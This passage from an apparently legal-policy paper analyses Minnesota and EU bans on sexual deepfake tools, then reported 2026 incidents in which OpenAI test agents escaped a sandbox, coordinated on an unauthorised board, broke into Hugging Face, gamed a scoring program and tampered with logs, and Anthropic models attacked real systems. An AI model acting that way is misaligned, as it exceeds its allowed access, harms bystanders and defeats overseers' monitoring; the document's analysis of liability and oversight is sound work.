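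The outcome must also be possible without "significant technical modification" of the system. If somebody retrains a downloadable model on pornography, the original developer is not responsible for what it then produces, though whoever supplies the altered version may be. Deleting a filter by changing one line of code is hardly a significant modification, so a developer that releases its software openly cannot rely on a filter that is this easy to remove. Cleaning the training data helps more because its effect remains in the downloaded model.

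Finally, the provider must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the material and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. Recital 12 lists possible measures:

- cleaning the training data
- training the model to refuse
- filtering prompts and outputs
- detecting abuse
- acting on complaints

The list is close to the one in the complaints against xAI. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking account of foreseeable ways of getting round them. Because the state of the art advances, a filter that passes today may fail in two years even if the law stays the same. The word "demonstrably" also gives providers a reason to keep their test results.

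The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital requires only a sufficient reduction. A recital can guide the reading of an article but cannot overrule it, so a strict regulator could ask for more than the recital suggests. But no filter has ever stopped everything, and reading "reliably" as "always" would make the words "reasonable and adequate" meaningless.

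When somebody bypasses the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. A company that runs its model on its own servers, and can block a workaround the same day, must therefore do more than a developer whose model people have already downloaded. An open-source licence does not by itself exempt a provider, because the AI Act's general exemption for open-source software doesn't cover prohibited practices.

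#### A harm-category rule with a defect test inside

This second way of breaking the ban closely resembles a claim for defective design. The European regulator, like a court hearing such a claim, has to ask whether the maker should have expected the misuse, could reasonably have prevented it, and fixed the problem once it knew. State-of-the-art safeguards take the place of the reasonable alternative design that many American courts require.

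Naming the harm nevertheless changes the result in two ways. Under ordinary product law, a maker can argue that a user who deliberately abuses somebody with its product is a criminal, and that the crime is not a defect in the product. The legislators ruled out that argument by deciding in advance that providers must guard against this particular abuse. They also removed the need for an injury, so a regulator can act without showing that a woman fell ill or even finding her.

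The ban also leaves a gap for general-purpose models because it applies to AI systems, not to models as such. A company that sells only access to a bare model probably isn't the provider of any forbidden system. The app builder that connects to the model is the provider, and it has to add safeguards to a model it didn't train. Early drafts of the AI Act left start-ups with much the same problem.

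The Commission's AI Office enforces the ban where one corporate group makes both the model and the system, and where the system is part of a very large online platform. Grok meets both conditions. For systems inside such platforms, the starting point, according to the preamble, is the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. That is a concern with X, whose published assessments had left Grok out. National authorities supervise most other systems.

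The two bans also differ in the pictures and people they cover:

| | Minnesota | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Nude made with the person's consent | Unlawful | Lawful if the consent is explicit |
| Realistic picture of the person in a bikini | Possibly unlawful | Outside the ban |
| Faked sexual audio | Outside the act | Within the ban |
| User who makes the picture | Outside the act | Within the ban only if acting professionally |
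| Lawsuit by the person shown | Yes, for up to triple damages | Not under the ban itself |

The last row may be less absolute than it looks. A woman whose doctor has diagnosed a psychological injury could argue that the ban is one of the mandatory safety requirements whose breach creates a presumption of defect under the Product Liability Directive. If a court agreed, she could use a regulator's finding against the provider to prove much of her own case.

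### One model and 100,000 pictures

Suppose a company runs a general image model that people use for logos, birthday cards and holiday snaps. The company removed sexual images from the training data, trained the model to refuse requests for nudes, and checks every picture before the user sees it. Over a year the model makes a billion pictures. In 100,000 cases, a user gets past all three safeguards and obtains a realistic nude of a real person who did not consent.

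Under the Minnesota act, each of the 100,000 can be a violation. The company's best defence is the exemption for technical skill. If only an expert can defeat its filters, the company can argue that nudifying a picture with its service requires skill. But the exemption is for skill in shaping the picture, and most users will have copied a trick that somebody else found. If the defence fails, the maximum penalty is 100,000 times $500,000, or $50 billion.

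A court is unlikely to order that much, because the sum is a maximum, the US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and Minnesota would have trouble collecting for pictures with no connection to the state. Minnesota has about 1.7% of the American population. If all the users were Americans and spread evenly, about 1,700 of the pictures would come from there, with a maximum penalty of $850 million. That is still a large penalty for a failure rate of one picture in 10,000. The attorney general's lawyers noted that SpaceX, xAI's parent, had set aside over half a billion dollars for possible losses in litigation over these and other claims. Half a billion dollars would cover the maximum penalties for 1,000 pictures.

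In the European Union, the outcome depends on the company's safeguards, not on whether there were 100,000 pictures or 1,000. The regulator would accept that the company did not intend the pictures, but would find them foreseeable, and reproducible if the same tricks worked repeatedly. If the safeguards matched the best in the industry and the company closed each loophole soon after learning of it, the company has complied and owes nothing. If it left one widely known trick working for six months, it broke the law.

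The maximum fine for a prohibited practice under the AI Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $700 million, regardless of the number of images. A fine could reach $50 billion only if the company's turnover exceeded $700 billion.

A company in Europe has reason to bring its safeguards up to the state of the art, but little reason to go beyond it. In Minnesota, every additional picture a company blocks lowers its legal exposure, so it has reason to keep improving its safeguards. It also has reason to stop offering the feature there, since that is the only way to eliminate the exposure. Lawful users would then lose access, as xAI's users in Minnesota would if xAI carried out its plan to suspend features.

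The drawback of the European rule is that the 100,000 people in the pictures have no claim against the company under the ban if its safeguards were adequate. They can pursue the users if they can identify them, but material that Minnesota legislators received suggests that more than half of victims don't know who was responsible.

### Outside both definitions

The EU's definition leaves out many of the pictures that led to the ban. Recital 12 excludes realistic, partly nude depictions in which intimate parts are not visible, and Grok's users mostly generated images of women in bikinis and underwear. The legislators chose this limit partly to respect freedom of expression. But a user who cannot generate a nude can still post a realistic picture of a colleague in transparent underwear and dispute whether intimate parts are visible.

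The same tool can also be abused in ways that don't involve nudity. The attorney general's lawyers mention a British member of Parliament who sued xAI because Grok's users had made fake images of her being chloroformed and prepared for sexual assault. Neither ban seems to cover such an image if she is clothed and no sexual act is visible. Both bans would also allow an editing tool that removes a woman's headscarf or shows a living child as a corpse.

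Neither ban applies to a harm that nobody has yet described, however careless the supplier. Undressing apps had existed for years when the European Union agreed its first list of forbidden practices in December 2023, but the negotiators left them off. The Commission has to keep the list under review, but adding to it takes new legislation. The EU ban on sexual deepfake tools took about six months from the Grok scandal to adoption and almost five more to take effect, even with worldwide outrage and a bill that was already moving. A model that harmed people less visibly would probably go on doing so for longer.

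The second part of the European test could apply to almost any harm. A regulator could ask whether a dangerous outcome of any kind was foreseeable and reproducible, and whether the provider had adequate safeguards. But the legislators applied the test only to the two harms they named.

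## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent is a program that uses an AI model and software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. Nobody had told these agents to attack anyone outside the test, and OpenAI did not work out what they had done until a week after they finished. Unlike Grok's deepfakes, which users asked for, the break-in involved no user, and the model that did most of the damage was not for sale. Among the incidents of 2025 and 2026, this one comes closest to harm from an unforeseen capability.

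### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to its technical report, the company ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the later activity came from a research prototype that only a few employees used and that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with fewer restrictions than the version OpenAI sells.

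The agents got past the isolation on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service. OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour on its premises over six days: Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the board. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on every task in the test, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats.

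About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Early accounts had mentioned one or two. Hugging Face thought the intruder was looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. In both accounts, the company was a bystander, and the agents' task did not include damaging it.

The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. They also reached five customer datasets, according to a Hugging Face statement quoted in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and one agent copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one. Customers of two other companies were also affected. The agents stored material in one customer's account and broke into an application that another customer was running on the cloud service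 Modal. OpenAI's research systems were also affected, though the company says its customers' data was not. No physical injuries have been reported.

OpenAI's controls were meant to stop models from making outside connections, but the company had not expected agents in separate sandboxes to find one another and share what they learned. It had several warnings. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the internal service they would use again in July, and an internal team saw some of this around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. They closed the gaps they knew about, and security tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight,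 some early signals could have prompted a quicker response.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked it whether OpenAI's data were safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July it connected the alert to the break-in, and it told the public the next day. Its staff later locked away the prototype and stopped all work with it. *California Sues OpenAI Over Rogue AI Agent Hacks* (San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both briefly paused training of their most powerful models.

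### Anthropic's four incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, the Mythos 5 model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where anyone could have downloaded it.

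Anthropic's models attacked because their instructions for the exercise were to attack, but the company had got the target wrong. The models did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, meaning at odds with what its developers wanted, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly carried on. It found no attempt at concealment, whereas Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs.

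These accidents are quite different legally, because Anthropic's happened in a test environment that was built with outside systems within the agents' reach, whereas OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment.

### Whose intent?

Computer crime is an old harm category, and the agents' break-in at Hugging Face fits it well. The main US federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A prosecutor would have had an easy case against a person who did what the agents did.

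But the access must be intentional, and it is hard to find anyone who intended it. OpenAI's employees told the agents to solve exercises inside a sandbox. Courts can attribute an employee's intent to the company, but no employee is known to have wanted access to Hugging Face. The agents pursued the access persistently. A human employee who did the same would be the offender, but the law cannot charge a program, and the rules that make a company answer for its "agents" concern people who act on its behalf.

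The federal statute does not punish careless access. One of its offences covers people who recklessly cause damage, but the access must still be intentional. A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI knew enough by 5 July to be responsible for what followed, but this is a fair case only for carelessness. Anthropic's incidents fit the statute even less well, because a human tester who believed the target was simulated would have a good defence.

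Proving knowledge is also a problem in civil claims. The San Francisco Focal reports that in September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. The act requires knowing access and allows suits by owners or lessees of the computer or data who suffer a loss, so the nonprofit will probably have to explain why it is the right plaintiff. California's AB 316 bars the defense that the AI acted autonomously, but the plaintiff must still prove knowledge.

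### A product nobody had sold

American strict liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a defective product. OpenAI never released the research prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but the agents ran a version with reduced safeguards that no customer could buy, so a claimant would struggle to show that the product on the market caused the harm. The European Union's directive also does not cover products that never reach the market.

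The type of loss is another obstacle. Hugging Face lost secrets and staff time, and had to clean up its systems. Courts call such losses purely economic when they do not follow from injury or property damage, and product liability generally leaves them to contract law. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that covered the intrusion. It also could not claim under the European directive, which is open only to natural persons. A hobbyist whose private dataset the agents copied could sue in principle, but the directive covers the destruction or corruption of data, not copying.

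Negligence law does not require a product, so it suits this case better. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI restarted dangerous tests two days after finding that its agents had taken over an internal service. But Hugging Face would still have to recover an economic loss from a stranger, and in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) California's Supreme Court barred local businesses from recovering income they lost when a gas company's leak drove customers away. Hugging Face would reply that intruders altered its systems, which is closer to property damage than lost income is. Courts have disagreed about whether tampering with data counts as property damage.

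### Conformity duties before release

Conformity rules identified the danger best. The EU's Code of Practice, published a year before the break-in, already included cyberattacks and loss of control among its mandatory subjects. It is much less clear whether the duties behind the code applied to a model in testing.

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. On a plain reading, the Act did not cover the prototype, since OpenAI never meant to sell it. Arguably it did, because providers of systemic-risk models must assess risks from a model's development as well as its use, and under a recital such models should always be subject to the relevant duties, even when a company uses its own model only internally. The Commission would have some trouble, though, relying on a recital against a model that never reached the market. Its threat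 to recall models, made after the summer's incidents, would also mean little for the prototype, since a recall applies to models already on the market.

The Act clearly covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which Europeans could use. The Code, which OpenAI signed, gives a provider five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. OpenAI connected its model to the break-in on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. The MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU heard of the break-in from a blog post, but OpenAI published the news on 21 July, so his complaint does not prove that any report was late. The Commission could not have punished a late report then, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

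### Three state laws on reporting

American legislators came closer to writing a rule for this case. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, even if the model has not been sold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, which describes the OpenAI incident fairly well.

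Under the narrower reporting duty, a developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Most types of reportable incident involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, which the statute sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. None of these happened at Hugging Face. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

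OpenAI might have had to report under that last provision. The test was designed to provoke hacking, but the agents also tried to tamper with logs, which was not part of the test. OpenAI calls the abilities they showed "a critical shift in the security landscape", which would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the risk had not grown. Its lawyers could answer that the logs belonged to an exercise and that stealing a dataset caused far less than a billion dollars in damage. They might also dispute whether the prototype used more than 10^26 operations, since OpenAI describes it only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

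If the reporting duty applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due on 4 August, two weeks after the incident became public.

New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which must publish safety frameworks and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. If it had been in force in July, and the takeover that staff found on 5 July had counted as an incident, a report would have been due by 8 July, the day the agents got out and three days before they got into Hugging Face's systems. The California deadline, counted from the same discovery, fell on 20 July, by which time the attack was over.

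Even a prompt report would not have stopped the tests unless someone in government had read it, understood it and persuaded OpenAI to wait. Illinois's SB 315 helps a little by bringing in outsiders earlier. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that the governor signed the law in July 2026, that it takes effect at the start of 2027, and that from 2028 it requires yearly independent audits of large developers, the first that any state has required. A competent auditor who examined OpenAI's sandbox in June might have found that it leaked, but one who checked only that the company had a sandbox policy would have found nothing wrong.

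So in July 2026 only California's law could have applied, and its list of reportable incidents did not specifically include a developer's model breaking into someone else's computers, which is what had happened.

### *California v. OpenAI*

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not base his case on that law when he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two much older sources, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance provisions.

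The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models under strict controls and constant monitoring. The state must show what OpenAI said about its safety practices and that its actual practices differed, and OpenAI's own technical report provides much of the evidence for the difference. The state does not need to show that the prototype was a product or that anybody intended the attack.

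A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares, such as a factory's fumes over a town. Bonta argues that testing dangerous models in a leaky environment endangers everybody who relies on a connected computer. The best precedent for his argument is California's lead-paint litigation, in which a state appeals court in 2017 made former manufacturers pay to clean up older houses because they had promoted the paint for homes while knowing it was harmful. But lead paint was in many houses, whereas OpenAI's agents are known to have entered a limited number of systems, and the rest of the public has so far faced only a risk. OpenAI can also say that it has already shut down the prototype and rebuilt its test environment, leaving little for a judge to order it to fix.

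Bonta responds by pointing to the number of other incidents. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. He alleges that agents also got into foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. These are allegations so far, and "lost control" may cover anything from a hack to an agent that opened a forbidden web page.

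Foreseeability matters most to the nuisance claim. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He points out that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, but the events of May to early July are better evidence because they concern these agents and this environment. OpenAI's best reply is that the July escape depended on a previously unknown flaw, and that its staff had closed the known ones. But a company that has just watched its agents find one unknown flaw should expect them to find another.

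The California Attorney General asks for orders to stop the practices and abate the nuisance. He also wants restitution, OpenAI's profits from the practices, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on what a judge counts as a violation. Eighty incidents and two defendants would come to $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If the judge counted each person in California who received a misleading assurance, and there were a million of them, the total would be $5 billion. Judges have wide discretion and would be unlikely to go near that sum. Since none of the penalties would go to Hugging Face, the court orders probably matter most.

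OpenAI has so far responded to the lawsuit with a press statement. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), company spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also mentioned the company's published reports, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with Attorney General Bonta. Bonta, whose subpoena has been outstanding since the end of September, calls that cooperation stonewalling.

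Pusateri is right that the problem is general. Besides the Anthropic case, CNN covered a similar one in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express covered another in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). These cases help the defence by suggesting that such models are hard for everybody to contain, but they also make it harder to call the danger surprising.

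#### Iowa's count on testing

In an August letter to OpenAI, written with other states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained that the company had never confirmed that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), which announced the letter, gives the number of states as 15. On 14 October, Iowa was one of eight states that filed separate but coordinated suits, which mostly concern ChatGPT's effects on its users.

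All eight lawsuits cite rogue agents as evidence that OpenAI's safety promises were false. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Iowa also has a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. A company can avoid liability for false promises by promising less, but a count over testing would still apply if the company had openly said its sandbox might leak and then run the tests anyway. The testing count is also harder to win, because consumer-protection law covers dealings with consumers, and an internal test involves none. Iowa's court would have to accept that Iowans have a legal interest in how a San Francisco company runs its experiments.

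### Was only the route new?

A sceptic can say that the agents only found a new route to a harm people had already predicted. The Code of Practice named cyberattacks and loss of control in 2025, and SB 53 mentioned models that evade oversight. OpenAI was running the test because it expected its models to be good at hacking.

The objection is right about the capability, which is all its proponents need, and the route was not entirely new either. Agents had already used the same internal service to reach the internet in May. Only the particular flaw was new, and security engineers assume that software has flaws they haven't found.

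Earlier warnings predicted the models' behaviour less well than their hacking ability. Most warnings about AI and hacking concerned criminals or governments using a model against targets they chose, a threat developers can address by having the model refuse suspicious requests. Warnings about loss of control did concern models acting on their own, but they usually described something more distant and dramatic than a few hundred agents attacking a company to do well on a test. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of agents attacking anyone without authorisation. Anthropic had also prepared for a model that could hack, but apparently not for one that would downplay evidence that its victim was real.

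How much of this a court would excuse depends on how specifically it describes the failure, as with a medical app's mistakes. Anyone who built a sandbox could foresee that models under test might get out and do harm, but not that twelve hundred agents would set up a message board and attack Hugging Face. The broad description seems fairer for judging OpenAI, because the missing precautions did not depend on guessing the details. Stopping the tests after the alert on 27 June would have prevented the July attack without anyone having to predict what the agents would do next.

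Legislators had named the danger in their rules, but those rules gave Hugging Face no obvious claim. Criminal law required human intent, the product rules mostly applied only after a sale, and California's reporting duty was written mainly for deaths and billion-dollar losses. Bonta therefore had to rely on a nuisance law from 1872.

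## What incident records show about when laws named a harm

Several organisations keep lists of harm from AI, mostly built from news reports. These lists help show how often laws lag behind events, as they did with OpenAI's agents. They allow a rough estimate of how many recent harms a statute had already named. They also help date the first case of a harm, from which one can count the months until a legislature or court dealt with it.

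### How the lists work

The AI Incident Database is a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a report of harm or near harm from an AI system, and human editors review it and give each new event an ID number. These numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026, but they are not a count of incidents. Editors recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Globaia, which cites Stanford's AI Index. TechRound reports 346 for 2025, and the figures probably differ because editors keep adding older events.

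The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to track AI incidents. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and picks out events that involve AI. Language models then sort the events. An incident has caused actual harm, such as an injury or a breach of rights, while a hazard could plausibly do so. In early December 2026 the monitor's public page, *AIM*, listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, up from about 18,935 some three weeks earlier, an increase of nearly 30 a day. Many entries record only what someone said. The hazards include a warning by Elon Musk that uncontrolled AI could wipe out humanity, and a German official's forecast that 800,000 jobs will disappear.

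The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tracker takes its events from the AI Incident Database rather than collecting its own, and a language model sorts them by risk, cause and severity. In November 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* counted 1,600 events. The categories come from MIT's risk repository, which groups 1,725 risks that experts think could occur, drawn from 74 earlier frameworks, under 24 headings.

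Because the lists overlap, adding up their totals would count many events twice. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and a third list, the AIAAIC Repository. They removed duplicates and OECD entries in which no harm had occurred, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026.

Deliberate misuse is the largest category of incidents. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which covered about 1,200 incidents, attributed 35% to malicious actors and 22% to failures and limitations of AI systems. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 incidents with malicious actors, or about 27% of all incidents. Among incidents from 2025, the share for malicious actors was 57%. The tracker's current version has the same two categories at the top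 but gives no percentages. TechRound's figures for 2025 are consistent with this pattern, with deepfakes in 179 of 346 cases.

### What the lists leave out

A rising incident count can mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes for incidents involving American chatbot users who talk about suicide. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025 in the OECD monitor. After removing duplicates and general articles, they had one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

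They then estimated the number of such conversations, mainly from figures OpenAI had published about its users. The estimate rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them in 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. Bad responses therefore rose by two-thirds but fell from 60% to 33% of the total. The estimates apply one company's data to a whole market, and most of these conversations presumably did not end in injury. Still, 4 million bad responses is far more than the three recorded cases would suggest.

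The editors' interests also shape the record. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. After reading about faked videos in Kosovo's election, Atherton searched back through the local press, and 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. His search found cases that the international press had ignored, but it also means that Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 entries on political influence, the second-largest group.

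Incident records rarely include harms that develop slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that growing dependence on a chatbot seldom produces a single event that a newspaper can report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that reporters lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. Other harms go unrecorded because nobody connects them with AI. Job applicants rejected by ranking software, for example, usually get no explanation. Only five of Atherton's 148 entries concern employment, pricing or profiling.

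Companies do little to fill these gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues found that firms that supply or use the AI systems reported fewer than 2% of incidents. OpenAI reported losses of control to California's attorney general but not to the public, which suggests how much can happen without the public knowing. The EU AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to publish those reports.

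A subtler problem is that classifying incidents with hindsight can hide what was new about them, which matters most for unforeseen capabilities. Allmendinger and colleagues put every incident under one of MIT's 24 headings, so the break-in at Hugging Face could be listed under "security vulnerabilities" next to an ordinary hack. Readers might conclude that experts had foreseen every incident because each one fitted an existing category, but the method required every incident to fit one.

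### How many harms had a statute already named?

Atherton's list gives the title of every new entry, so a rough estimate is possible. Of the 148 titles, 23 mention ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok or OpenAI's models. The test is whether a statute in the place where the harm occurred had already named that kind of harm at the time.

| What the entry concerns | Entries | Had a statute named it? |
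|---|---|---|
| A killing, an attack or stalking in which a chatbot allegedly played a part | 6 | Yes, as the user's crime |
| Phishing, CSAM, a false police report, tricking a trading bot out of $200,000 | 4 | Yes, as the user's crime |
| False citations or quotations in court filings | 2 | No, but court rules covered it |
| Student data entered into a chatbot, covert foreign influence, the Hugging Face break-in | 3 | Arguable |
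| A suicide, a suicide attempt or delayed medical care after a chatbot's replies | 3 | No |
| Wrong answers about news images, undisclosed use of AI, attempts to unmask people in redacted photographs, details of a test escape posted online | 5 | No |

On this reading, a statute had named the harm in 10 of 23 cases (43%), or in 15 (65%) if all five doubtful cases count as named. The biggest judgement is how to count the six entries on violence. Every country forbids murder and stabbing, but those laws do not mention a chatbot that helps to plan an attack or feeds a delusion. If a statute must have named the AI's part in the harm, these six no longer count and the share falls to 17%.

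The incident titles are brief, and many describe allegations. Using a Morse code message to get a bot to hand over tokens may be theft in some countries but not in others. The break-in at Hugging Face is a doubtful case because the law names unauthorised access but requires that a person intended it.

A broader count gives a similar result. Entries about faked pictures and voices rarely name the software, so this count assumes that a general-purpose model made them. It excludes only robotaxis, facial recognition, pricing software and similar systems, leaving 118 entries. A statute had named the harm in about 50 of them, or 42%: all 27 scams, 11 of the 12 entries on sexual images, the 6 on violence, 5 computer crimes and the false police report. The two counts agree partly by chance, since scams make up more than half of the 50. The narrower count is more suitable for readers who doubt that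 a voice cloner is a general-purpose model.

Some harms lack a statute for reasons other than oversight. The broader count includes 25 entries on political influence, and many legislators would hesitate to ban a misleading video about a politician even if they had foreseen it. Only the two entries on escapes from testing, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, come close to showing a strictly unforeseen capability. In most of the others, people used a known ability for an old purpose, or a chatbot gave a kind of answer that its makers knew was a risk.

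For comparison with product rules, an estimated 5% of the incidents in MIT's tracker would fall under the EU AI Act's bans and 26% under its high-risk rules, which leaves more than two-thirds outside both. A model assigned these labels, and they are not very reliable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test on ten incidents in which two experts agreed only moderately on the Act's risk levels. Four of the eight language models tested did worse than chance until the researchers rewrote the instructions.

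A company may foresee a harm that no legislature has named. US law requires listed companies to disclose important risks to investors, and Allmendinger and colleagues compared these disclosures with 1,901 incidents. In 45% of cases, the company had already disclosed that type of risk. In 50%, it mentioned the risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular report. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media. An earlier disclosure would help an injured person prove that the company foresaw the danger. The lack of one is weak evidence that the company didn't foresee it, because companies only have to disclose risks that matter to investors.

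### The lag, harm by harm

For each of six harms, the table below lists the earliest incident in the records or well-known press reports and the dates when statutes took effect. The brackets show how long before or after that incident each statute took effect.

| Harm | Earliest incident | First statute naming it | First product-liability suit | First ruling on such a suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
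| AI-generated CSAM | March 2023 | 1995, Britain (28 years before) | Early 2026 (3 years after) | None reported |
| Sexual deepfakes of adults | December 2017 | July 2019, Virginia (19 months after) | January 2026 (8 years after) | None reported |
| Voice-clone fraud | March 2019 | By September 2025, Pennsylvania (6½ years after) | None known | None known |
| Chatbot-linked self-harm | March 2023 | November 2025, New York (32 months after) | October 2024 (19 months after) | May 2025 (26 months after) |
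| Fabricated legal citations | March 2023 | None known | None known | None known |
| Agent intrusions | June 2026 | None known | None known | None known |

The starting date for CSAM is the month when the Internet Watch Foundation found a guide to making it with an image model. Britain's ban on "pseudo-photographs", which Parliament added to the 1978 Act in 1994, took effect in 1995. Sexual deepfakes reached the news in December 2017, when the website Motherboard reported that a Reddit user was putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos. In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to a fraudster who had apparently cloned his German boss's voice. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had spent weeks talking to a chatbot. That month two New York lawyers filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

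The earliest recorded agent intrusion differs between incident lists. The AI Incident Database dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11 July 2026, but an OECD entry mentions that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website in June. Australia's prime minister responded in November by announcing a regulator that would require rapid reports of such incidents.

A product-liability suit came before a statute in only one of the six cases. In that case, families sued over chatbots and self-harm 13 months before New York's law took effect. They had a recognised injury and an identifiable company to sue. Victims of sexual deepfakes usually had neither, because the harm was seldom physical and the people behind the tools were often anonymous. For them, the statute came six and a half years before the product claim. San Francisco's city attorney sued 16 deepfake pornography sites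 in August 2024, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database, but he alleged breaches of state and federal law, not a defective product.

Existing law sometimes covered a harm that no statute had yet named. Fraud is illegal whatever voice the fraudster uses. The 1991 US robocall law covers any "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that this includes voices made with AI, less than three weeks after calls imitating President Biden reached voters in New Hampshire. Because the statute was broadly worded and the regulator was willing to interpret it, this was much faster than passing a new law.

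Fabricated citations led to a court ruling even faster. Since 1983 a federal court rule has required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing. In June 2023, less than four months after the brief, the judge fined the two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000. The judge did not need to decide whether ChatGPT was defective or whether its maker should have foreseen the misuse. The sanction did not end the practice, and ten of Atherton's 148 entries concern false citations or quotations in court papers.

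### Reading the lags with care

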